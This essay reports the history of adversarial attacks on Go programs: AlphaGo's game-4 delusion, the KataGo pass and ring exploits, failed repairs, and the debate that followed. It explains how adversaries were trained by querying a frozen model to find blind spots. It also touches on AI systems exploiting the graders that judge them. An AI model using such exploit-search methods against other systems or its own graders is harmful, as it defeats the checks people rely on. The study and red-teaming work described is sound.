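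That is a reasonable answer about when to release a medical system. DeepMind's testing had even found the delusions before the match, though it hadn't prevented this one. But a doctor can't use that answer to judge a particular recommendation. Testing might show that a system is badly wrong in one case out of a thousand, and the doctor would still have to decide whether this is the one. Move 37 and the moves after 87 all looked like mistakes, but only the later ones were. The program's confidence wouldn't necessarily help either, since it was 70 percent when AlphaGo made its worst error.

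Irpan thought game 4 showed that an AI could go from "smart" to "insane" in a second. In the notes on that game, he expected human-level AI in 20 to 40 years and thought research on its risks had about the right amount of money. After a discussion on Facebook, he changed his estimate to 30 to 55 years, with less confidence, but also decided that the research could use more funding.

### Looking for a second collapse

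AlphaGo erred again early in game 5, missing a well-known tactical trick and falling behind in the bottom right corner. Hassabis tweeted that it had made a bad mistake. Irpan noticed that game 4 dominated the commentary. Chris Garlock, one of the English-language commentators, kept asking Redmond whether AlphaGo's moves meant it was about to collapse again. AlphaGo didn't collapse, and Lee resigned after 280 moves, when people estimated that he was behind by 2.5 points.

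The developers had made the same wrong guess. Silver told Fridman that the team was convinced AlphaGo was having another delusion, and realized only in the last few moves that it had correctly predicted a win. He concluded that designers should trust a system once it exceeds their own ability. Game 5 supports that, but by the same rule they would have trusted the 70 percent estimate in game 4. The commentators also had reason to be suspicious, since the flaw had appeared in one game out of five, but they were wrong to treat every strange move as a sign of it.

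### How the flaw seemed to disappear

In his June 2016 talk, Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. The person who took the notes thought DeepMind had mostly trained it for longer. Someone in the audience asked how many more holes of this kind the network had.

Around New Year, an online account called Master won 60 games in a row against top professionals, including three against Ke Jie. It turned out to be a new version of AlphaGo. Ke had once written that AlphaGo might beat Lee "but not me", and Sixth Tone reported that he now doubted he could win easily. In May 2017 he lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. According to Okun, who covered the event, Silver said Master was three stones stronger than the version that had played Lee, but warned that this advantage might not carry over to games against people.

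In Wuzhen, The Verge's reporter heard more about the one game AlphaGo had lost to Lee than about the four it had won. Hassabis told the audience that DeepMind had worked hard to fix the "knowledge gaps" Lee had exposed. He was confident AlphaGo had improved, but said DeepMind couldn't be sure until it played someone like Ke.

DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat an earlier version 100–0. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go in the same way. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says that the team had collected 100 positions that caused delusions, and that AlphaZero came to judge all of them correctly without special training on them. When the team restarted from new random settings, training fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

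Silver said that self-play lets a program find and correct its own errors. Fridman asked whether fixing one error might create others. Silver said that it does, but that training would still eventually lead to perfect play if the program could store every position in a table. Go has far too many positions for that, so real programs rely on networks that generalize from the positions they have seen, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those networks. Self-play also can't correct a misjudgment about a kind of position that never comes up when the program plays itself.

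Even so, people had good reasons to think that the flaw was gone. A program that still lost one game in five would win 60 in a row less than twice in a million attempts, and one that lost one game in twenty would do it only about 5 percent of the time. But the professionals in those 60 games were trying to play good Go, and DeepMind already knew about the 100 test positions. The results showed that the old delusions had become rare or disappeared, but they were much weaker evidence about whether someone searching for new ones would find them.

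Over time the lost game also got less attention. Hassabis (2026) marks the match's tenth anniversary in *From games to biology and beyond*. He writes that move 37 "defined" the match and doesn't mention game 4.

Lee was less confident that programmers had fully removed such flaws. When he retired in 2019, he said he had won because of a bug in AlphaGo's response to a "tricky" move, according to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019). Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as saying that Fine Art, a strong Chinese program, still had the same sort of bug. It rarely lost to people, even when it gave them a two-stone head start, but "when it loses, it loses in a strange way".

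## How Go programs were beaten, and the attempts to repair them

In 2019, Lee Sedol thought that Fine Art still had a bug, but he knew of no reliable way to trigger it. Three years later, researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo. Players have since exploited the weakness it found in Fine Art too, though nobody has shown that this was the bug Lee meant.

### The rules that matter here

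Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same color that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board.

An eye is an empty space that a group completely surrounds. An opponent can fill a group's only eye as the last step in capturing it, but a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can make them, and dead if it can't avoid capture. Sometimes two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, so the one that runs out of liberties first is captured. A player who miscounts liberties in such a race may play elsewhere when they need to defend.

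A player can also pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Researchers had mostly trained adversarial policies against simulated robots, which were worse than people at their tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a system far better than people. Their adversary started with a random network and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

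They also changed the adversary's search. KataGo's search, like AlphaGo's, models the opponent as playing the same way the program itself does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict the moves on KataGo's turns. It could therefore find moves that would fail against a sensible opponent but led KataGo into a blunder. The adversary could get the network's output for any position but could not read its parameters, the same access that anyone with a running copy of the program has.

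An adversary trained only against KataGo's strongest network would probably lose every game and learn slowly. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against a weak one and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. For their main attack, they then raised the strongest network's visits in steps, from 1 (no search) to 131,072.

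The amount of computing used to train the attacks matters, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" measures it in days of work by one V100, a type of graphics processor, and estimates that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 days. The adversary for the first attack took 20.4 days, or 0.13 percent of that, and the one that found the cyclic exploit took 2,223 days, or 14 percent. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 days, which lowers the 14 percent to 10 percent.

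### The attack that made KataGo pass

In the first attack, from 2022, the adversary took one corner, left most of the board to KataGo, and scattered a few stones through KataGo's area that any experienced player would consider dead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The match used computer scoring rules, under which dead stones stay on the board unless they are inside provably safe territory. An empty area that touches stones of both colors counts for neither player, so KataGo got no points for most of its area, and the adversary won with the points from its whole corner.

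The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo's network without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

Some people objected that this was a win on a technicality. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and by that custom KataGo had won easily. Perhaps it had learned to pass when a person would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input. KataGo had also trained on these rules. Its author, David Wu, estimated that a few percent of its training games used exactly these rules, or as many as 10 to 20 percent counting rules that differed only in details irrelevant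 to the attack.

That answers the charge of unfairness well, since KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing the scattered stones. But the objection is right that the flaw had little practical importance. Someone playing KataGo under human rules would never notice it, and a small amount of search largely removed it. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent. A version that simulated KataGo's search exactly, which needed more compute, won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16. The attack therefore worked against a network that plays like a weak professional, but not against KataGo at superhuman strength.

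This attack was also easy to block. The researchers added a rule that KataGo could not pass until its only legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before. But the patch created a small flaw. In some positions, whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to move there because it could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

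### The ring, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. About 40 percent of the way through training, the adversary was winning by trapping large groups of various shapes, but this failed when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. By the halfway point it was mostly trapping ring-shaped groups, and toward the end it began to beat versions of KataGo that searched a lot.

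One game analyzed in detail shows how the exploit works. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began to build a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let Black take the center.

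Around move 74, White started to use its "dead" stones. Over about the next hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left from the outside, while Black's stones formed a closed ring around the small white group.

Until White's move 189, one simple move would have saved the ring and kept Black far ahead. The team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring could not escape, and Black had no chance of catching up, though the game went on for another 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the capture.

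Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 of its games against this adversary. The unpatched version lost 973 of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, which is far more than it needs for superhuman play. With a million visits it lost 82 percent of its games, and with ten million it lost 72 percent. Each of those two figures comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Ten million visits per move is impractical in an ordinary game because a single move takes over an hour even on high-end home computers.

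More search does help KataGo find winning moves. The researchers took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, each of them KataGo's last chance to avoid losing. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The fully trained adversary made this harder by setting traps that required KataGo to look further ahead. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins. The team also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when allowed to examine a billion positions in each.

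### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, learned Go in much the same way as KataGo. The adversary had never played either of them, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 percent). It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its opponents'. These win rates are low, but the adversary is such a weak player that it should have won no games. Its rank was about 17 kyu, which is novice level, after the team let the public play against it on KGS for a month.

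Kellin Pelrine, who learned the exploit from the adversary's game records, was much better at adapting it to other programs. He won 14 of his 15 games on KGS without help, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits. In the KataGo game, he had his inner group ready by move 36. By move 95, he had made KataGo's best move filling the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. In the game where he gave a KGS bot a nine-stone handicap, his encirclement had many gaps, and the bot could easily have saved itself by capturing some of his stones, but it never did.

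Other people have since repeated the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy, a commercial program. The programs probably share a weakness, because a memorized sequence of moves would not have worked against so many opponents.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

David Wu has proposed an explanation. As far as anyone knows, all of these programs used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbors, so information can travel only one step per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

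He thinks the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. At each stone, it takes the total arriving from one side, adds any liberties next to that stone, and sends the new total on. In a nearly surrounded line of 16 stones with four liberties left, the total is 4 when it reaches the far end, which is correct. If the ends join to make a ring, the total keeps going around and the same liberties are counted again. It is 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 32.

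If the enemy group inside the ring also has four liberties, the race is even and the owner of the ring has to act immediately. But a network that counts eight liberties for the ring will rate it as safe and recommend a move elsewhere.

To count correctly, the network would have to track where each total came from, which is harder to learn. Learning this would also help very little, because large rings in danger of capture rarely occur naturally. Wu estimates that they appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and easy to recognize within a few layers.

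In an online discussion in 2023, Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right, though the details might be wrong and other factors might contribute. He was confident mainly that the flaw came primarily from the limits of convolutional networks combined with the shortage of rings in the training games.

Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgment usually disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Another participant had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve enclosed groups. Wu replied that this contrast supported the ring explanation. He had also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

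Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside KataGo's network. They compared its internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (maps of the board that the layer computes) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on rings.

This is strong evidence that the closed loop itself causes the error, but weaker evidence for the running-totals explanation, because nobody has shown that those channels count liberties.

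### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Targeted fixes had dealt with KataGo's earlier known weaknesses. For example, Go programs often misread ladders, which are long diagonal chases that beginners learn early. KataGo avoids this problem because separate, ordinary code works out the ladders and gives the network the answer. To address the weakness involving rings, Wu changed the training games.

In December 2022 he selected positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's games against itself then started from these positions. As players online found new kinds of ring, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

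This worked very well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the KataGo network released in May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 test games without search and in all 400 with search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the repaired networks. It began winning again, taking 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but it had adapted to the repaired networks by building the ring along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old, unrepaired KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent.

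Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained against ring-shaped groups of stones for a year. After further training, their adversary won 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and 27 percent when it used 65,536. The team's summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024), interprets the lower rate as a sign that attacks had become harder but the defense was still incomplete.

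They also found an attack on this network that did not use a ring, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return. But the rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier position, and meanwhile a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves illegal for this reason. The gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy it only when KataGo did not search.

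In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary that had won 65 percent of its games was winning 3 percent, and the gift attack won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made a larger, longer ring. After 293 more processor-days, it won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Its training, including all earlier stages, used 9 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

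The rise in win rates at 4,096 visits, from 47 to 65 to 75 percent, doesn't show that the repairs made KataGo worse, because each figure comes from a different adversary with different training. The adversary with the larger ring was a better attacker, since at 65,536 visits it also won 35 percent of its games against the December 2023 network, compared with 27 percent for the adversary made for that network.

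A human player in KataGo's place could have handled any of these rings by capturing the stones inside before losing the ring itself. The repairs made the exploit harder for a human attacker, at least for a while. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the 65 percent attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring.

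### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's method relied on people to find new attacks and choose positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate it, starting from the KataGo network of June 2022. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few percent of its games if it searched. It had also become slightly weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66 percent of its games to the network it had started from. The team then trained the adversary once more, and the adversary won 59 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The adversary's total training used 26 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

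They also trained two adversaries that were not part of the nine rounds. One left many of its own stones open to capture while it built a long ring. The other began each game by passing several times. At 512 visits these two won 81 and 91 percent of their games, but at 4,096 they won only 4 and 5 percent.

The 42 percent at 65,536 visits shows that the repaired program wasn't safe even with that much search. Someone who had seen only the other two results would probably have concluded that enough search made it safe. Progress in training an adversary is hard to predict, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is secure. Even the original adversary improved little for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

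Defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 processor-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. This favors the defender if there are only a few kinds of ring to learn. But KataGo seems to have learned each kind separately, even though the differences between them hardly matter to a person.

### A different kind of network

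If Wu was right that convolution, which passes information from neighbor to neighbor, was a large part of the problem, a transformer might avoid it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

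The transformer had the same flaw. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found it the easiest to exploit of the repaired or redesigned programs. The team then built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning but had a ring of stones. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. The estimate fell to 1.7 percent when the team swapped one stone to break the ring.

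In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu confirmed that the attack on the transformer still targeted a ring of stones, as did the attack that left many stones open to capture. In 2023 he had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Its failure shows that the flaw is not limited to convolutional networks, so the part of his explanation that blamed convolution now looks less likely. The other part still makes sense, because a network that rarely encounters large rings in training gets little practice at evaluating them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the program only trains against an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as it does.

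The experiment was limited because the transformer had less than 3 percent of the training that the June 2022 KataGo had. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. The adversary had also received more than four times as much training as the transformer, although most of that went into learning to beat KataGo.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes another approach, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it handled rings better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

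The table gives the win rates of the strongest ring attack on each network.

| Network attacked | Repair | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions in training | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 65% | 27% at 65,536 (35% for the later, larger ring) |
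| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated training against adversaries | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer | different kind of network | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

### Where things stood in late 2026

In May 2024, KataGo began to release larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. A major release in 2026 added support for transformers. Nobody appears to have published a test of the newer networks against an adversary trained to beat them. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed adversarial policies against KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs, citing the earlier research.

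People can still beat KataGo with ordinary play if it gives them a head start. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against it with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a ring.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks so that a program can train against many more of them, training with a varied group of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while people try to exploit it. Every adversary described here trained against a program that did not change, and the last idea would remove that advantage. As of late 2026, no published repair has made a top Go program able to withstand a new adversary trained to beat it.

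## What people concluded from the Go results

Wang and colleagues released the pass attack on KataGo in November 2022, newspapers reported Pelrine's wins in February 2023, and news that repairs had failed followed in June 2024. People disagreed about whether Go programs had ever been superhuman and whether the flaw mattered outside Go, but rarely about what had happened on the board, because the games were public.

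### Doubts that the programs were ever superhuman

Marcus had long wondered how AlphaGo would handle strange styles of play that weren't in its training games. In February 2023 he wrote about Pelrine's wins, driverless cars that fail in rare situations, and the wild errors that chatbots had made that week, all of which he thought had the same cause. The "deep" in deep learning, he wrote, refers to the layers of a neural network and doesn't imply "conceptual depth". Russell's comment to the Financial Times, which Marcus quoted, began "once again", so he too saw KataGo's defeat as part of a pattern.

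People have blind spots too, so a lost game doesn't prove that a player lacks understanding. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, which looks dead because its two eyes seem false, but is alive. He says people also misjudge it at first but usually grasp the idea once someone explains it. KataGo needed a great many examples of rings and still misjudges some. That difference in learning supports Marcus's view better than the losses do, though it concerns one kind of shape in one board game.

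A more sweeping version of his view appeared that month on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how the research overturned two of its author's beliefs. On hearing that a program had beaten KataGo, the author had assumed that the winner must be a very strong player and that no person could copy it. The author had also been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors firmly grasped basic ideas such as liberties and living groups.

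The author took KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts are so natural that any capable learner will end up using them. If so, a program that masters Go should learn what a liberty is. The post suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would remove, or so many errors that every repair would leave room for a new exploit. The author found the second possibility "very worrying". The 2024 tests fit that possibility better, since every repaired network lost to a new adversary. But most of the successful attacks still used rings, so KataGo may have one badly learned concept with many special cases rather than errors everywhere.

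Wu's explanation of the ring error in the same discussion suggests that KataGo learned the wrong concept because its faulty way of counting liberties gives the right answer in almost every normal game. If he is right, a learner reliably finds a natural concept only when it often meets cases where that concept and similar wrong ones give different answers.

### An argument over one title

The LessWrong post was first titled "Go has been un-solved: strong human players beat the strongest AIs", and several readers objected to "un-solved". A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. Wu told Go Magic that the largest Go board anyone has rigorously solved is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. The author replied that people in AI often call chess "solved" when they only mean programs play it better than anyone. The author thought they should stop saying this about Go for now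 and talk about it more like the video game StarCraft.

One commenter called the title "pretty misleading" because people had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found, after a training run that used 7 to 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The author replied that "you win games of chess, or go, by knowing things your opponent doesn't," and compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. Anyone would study Carlsen's games with a computer, and if it found a refutation of an opening he liked, they would play it. Nobody would then say that the computer had beaten Carlsen.

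The commenter wasn't convinced, and thought it would be "pretty borderline" whether someone had really beaten Carlsen if they had run a simulation of him millions of times to find a weakness. The author answered that nobody can memorize millions of variations, so the computer would have to reduce them to ideas, and a player who learns those ideas and applies them at the board has won in the usual sense. But the author agreed that if the computer discovered that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess.

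The author has the better argument about Pelrine's games. Pelrine chose every move himself, and he adapted the exploit to a program the adversary had never trained against. Weaker players could use it too. When RobertJasiek shared the news in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another Go player replied that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. But the commenter was right that the computer mattered. Wu recalled in the same thread that people had first found the weakness around 2020 or 2021, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used it to win until their adversary did.

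The comparison with chess preparation also leaves out that Carlsen would learn from his losses. A reader of Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs* made this point in November 2022. He imagined restarting a copy of Carlsen after each game, and thought that even a poor player would eventually find strategies that beat the copy, but that these would stop working on the real Carlsen as soon as he noticed his mistake. Other readers thought the poor player would never win. KataGo is in the same position as the copy, because its network stays the same between games unless someone retrains it.

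The LessWrong commenter had also claimed that the attack revealed a problem with KataGo, not with Go programs in general, because it didn't work against other programs. Tony Wang replied for the research team that even the adversary's 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo was far too high for such a weak player. By the Elo formula, someone who won that often against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3828, would have a rating of about 3245 and rank in the top 250. Wang added that a video showed the programs Fine Art and Golaxy misjudging rings.

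The commenter withdrew the claim and wrote that the weakness seemed to affect "~all the top Go AIs". They admitted they should have expected this, because attacks on one image-recognition network often work on others.

The post's author did not change their mind about the title. Wang's evidence was about how many programs had the flaw, so it gave the author no reason to change their views on whether anyone had solved Go or how much credit a person deserves for using a computer's discovery. The author still thought the match score was what counted, but agreed to rename the post because readers disliked "un-solved".

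The new title, "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", removed the technical error but made a much bigger claim, which is true only if "superhuman" means that no person can win by any method. KataGo still beats top professionals who play ordinary Go, and readers of the post kept calling it superhuman for that reason. When a newcomer asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, someone replied that the version he beat was still strongly superhuman, except against a person who knew its weakness.

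### A warning about more capable systems

Gleave and colleagues accepted that KataGo was superhuman and considered the flaw important for that reason. "Just because a system is capable does not mean it is robust," they wrote in July 2023, whereas many people had expected AI systems to stop being vulnerable to simple tricks once they became capable enough. The researchers concluded that, for now, it was unwise to use AI wherever security is critical. KataGo is enough to show that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but the advice about security needs more support, because the risk also depends on what an attacker could gain and what other protections are in place.

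They also argued that AlphaZero's approach is "intrinsically vulnerable", partly because DeepMind researchers had separately found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero. A LessWrong reader asked how they knew this was a different exploit. One of them replied that a board diagram in an early draft of DeepMind's paper didn't look like the capture of a ring. The reader then read the draft and thought it described something much like the pass attack. If so, DeepMind's result adds little to the case against AlphaZero, because the pass attack was easy to block.

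Gleave said that when he began the project, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find a flaw in a superhuman Go AI, and the other half thought such flaws obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident, and he later wished he had surveyed them.

His own view was somewhere in between. He thought that flaws were highly likely but didn't know how hard they would be to find, because KataGo's search might catch its network's mistakes. After the team blocked the pass attack, they considered canceling the next training run, but left it going because they had idle processors. A few days later the adversary suddenly started to win. Gleave came away believing that making systems larger improves their robustness less than he had thought. (In November 2022 he had told Marcus that finding an attack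 "wasn't that hard", but he was probably talking about the pass attack.)

Gleave also changed his mind about the danger of an AI system learning to exploit the blind spots of another AI that grades it. One reader replied that in current practice people keep checking the results and retraining the grader, which removes the blind spots the system has found. Developers would therefore need more human feedback, but the system wouldn't necessarily become dangerous. Gleave mostly accepted this for the simplest kind of training. He still worried about tasks too complicated for people to judge, because people couldn't correct the grader on those.

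The failed repairs of 2024 made the warning more convincing. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper called them "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Gleave said in the same article that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT soon. That comparison is loose because KataGo must choose a move in every position, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request and its makers can add a separate filter.

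Other people thought the same games made AI look less dangerous. One person wrote in another LessWrong post in February 2023 that they had expected adversarial policies to exist, but were surprised that a person could learn one so easily. They took this as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important that human intelligence has, which would make systems built with it less dangerous. Someone replied that an AI system could take over the world without being robust to every attack. That July, a commenter went further and said the flaw pointed toward an "A.I. winter", a period when progress and investment largely stop, but none had come by late 2026.

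Another commenter thought the finding was bad for safety because the exploit was so hard to find and so easy to use. An attacker with a fixed copy of a well-behaved model can search it for weaknesses for as long as necessary, and the exploit may need to work only once. People trying to stop a hostile AI system might not get the same chance, because it could keep retraining itself and they wouldn't have a copy to practice on. This argument is reasonable, but the Go experiments tested only the attack on a fixed copy.

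### Complaints that the result was oversold

The earliest complaints were about the pass attack. One Slashdot reader called it "basically a bug" and less interesting than the article made it sound. Another, who had followed computer Go for years, thought the researchers should be ashamed of the paper because they had set KataGo up to follow human customs at the end of the game. In fact, Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for following those customs. Other readers agreed that the flaw was real but weren't surprised by it. One was frustrated that anyone needed to see the program lose to realize that it didn't understand Go.

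Go players also complained about the reporting. A participant in *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) found it odd that Ars Technica said the researchers had "published a paper" when they had only submitted it and it was "getting negative reviews". He suggested waiting until after peer review, which was sensible advice. The later version, which included the ring exploit, appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2023.

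In a LessWrong discussion named after the paper's first title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo's developers deserved congratulations. Players want a program that passes when a person would, the commenter reasoned, and KataGo did so even though a cruder scoring rule would have penalized it. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo had trained under many sets of rules, and the first added a note that the situation was "less clearcut" than it had seemed. When the researchers released the ring exploit, a third commenter wrote that it addressed the worry about technicalities.

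Not everyone noticed that the exploit had changed. In February 2023, a LessWrong reader dismissed Pelrine's wins as a technicality and linked to the 2022 discussion as evidence. After someone explained that Pelrine had used a different exploit, the reader marked their own comment as probably incorrect. The objection was fair for the earlier pass attack, but the reader had applied it to games they hadn't looked at closely.

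People also disagreed about how long the flaw would last. In *Superhuman AI in the game Go*, glinden (2023) noted that most reports treated it as a single hole that programmers would easily close, and predicted that it would be harder to fix than most people expected. That July, a LessWrong commenter called the finding "a curiosity at best", saying that new training would almost certainly solve it. When another user asked for testable predictions, the commenter said they had meant only this weakness, not every weakness of its kind. glinden's prediction has held up better. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that as a research problem the issue is "still unsolved".

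Critics on a forum that often mocks the AI industry later objected to the researchers' language. *Beyond the Board* describes Go programs as "supposedly superhuman" and then, in the same paragraph, says the result shows how "even far superhuman AI systems can fail catastrophically". The critics called this "critihype", meaning criticism that repeats the industry's own hype. They thought the researchers had found an ordinary failure in a badly engineered program and presented it as further proof of the program's power.

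A Go player in that discussion took a middle position. He agreed that KataGo is superhuman by most measures but doubted that it is far superhuman, because strong players can usually work out why its moves are good. He thought it wins mainly by avoiding the small misjudgments that people make throughout a long game. He added that superhuman ability at one task is not so surprising, since a forklift is also superhuman at lifting.

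The critics have a point that "far superhuman AI" might make someone who doesn't know Go imagine a much more general kind of intelligence. But FAR AI, the nonprofit behind the research, didn't make KataGo, and the program's estimated rating gives the phrase some basis. "Far better than any professional at ordinary Go" would have been clearer, because it describes the same strength without suggesting that it extends to anything else.

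### Headlines and findings

The 2022 headlines made the pass attack look more impressive than it was. Slashdot announced that a "World-Class Go AI" had been defeated, and *Champion Model Is No Go* said in its headline an adversarial AI had beaten the "Master KataGo Algorithm". The report Slashdot quoted didn't mention that the attack mostly failed once KataGo searched even a little, so readers couldn't tell that the losing program was playing at the level of a weak professional.

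Headlines in 2023 presented the result as a human victory. cApStAn's *Human player defeats AI at the board game Go* lists several, including "Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI". These were accurate, since Pelrine had no computer helping him during the games, but they left out that he had learned the exploit from a program. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* explained in its text that he had "a bit of help" from a program that had played more than a million games against KataGo. Someone who saw only the headlines might have concluded that people were catching up with Go programs, when researchers had found a better way to look for flaws.

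The 2024 research was about repairs, but Scientific American covered it under the headline "Can AI Be Superhuman?", followed by the claim that the flaws "cast doubt" on it. The line underneath still called KataGo "a superhuman Go-playing system". The article reported the research well, except that it gave win rates without saying how much KataGo or the transformer had searched in each test. According to the article, adversaries won 91 percent of games against the version of KataGo trained on ring positions, 81 percent against the version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and repair, and 78 percent against the transformer.

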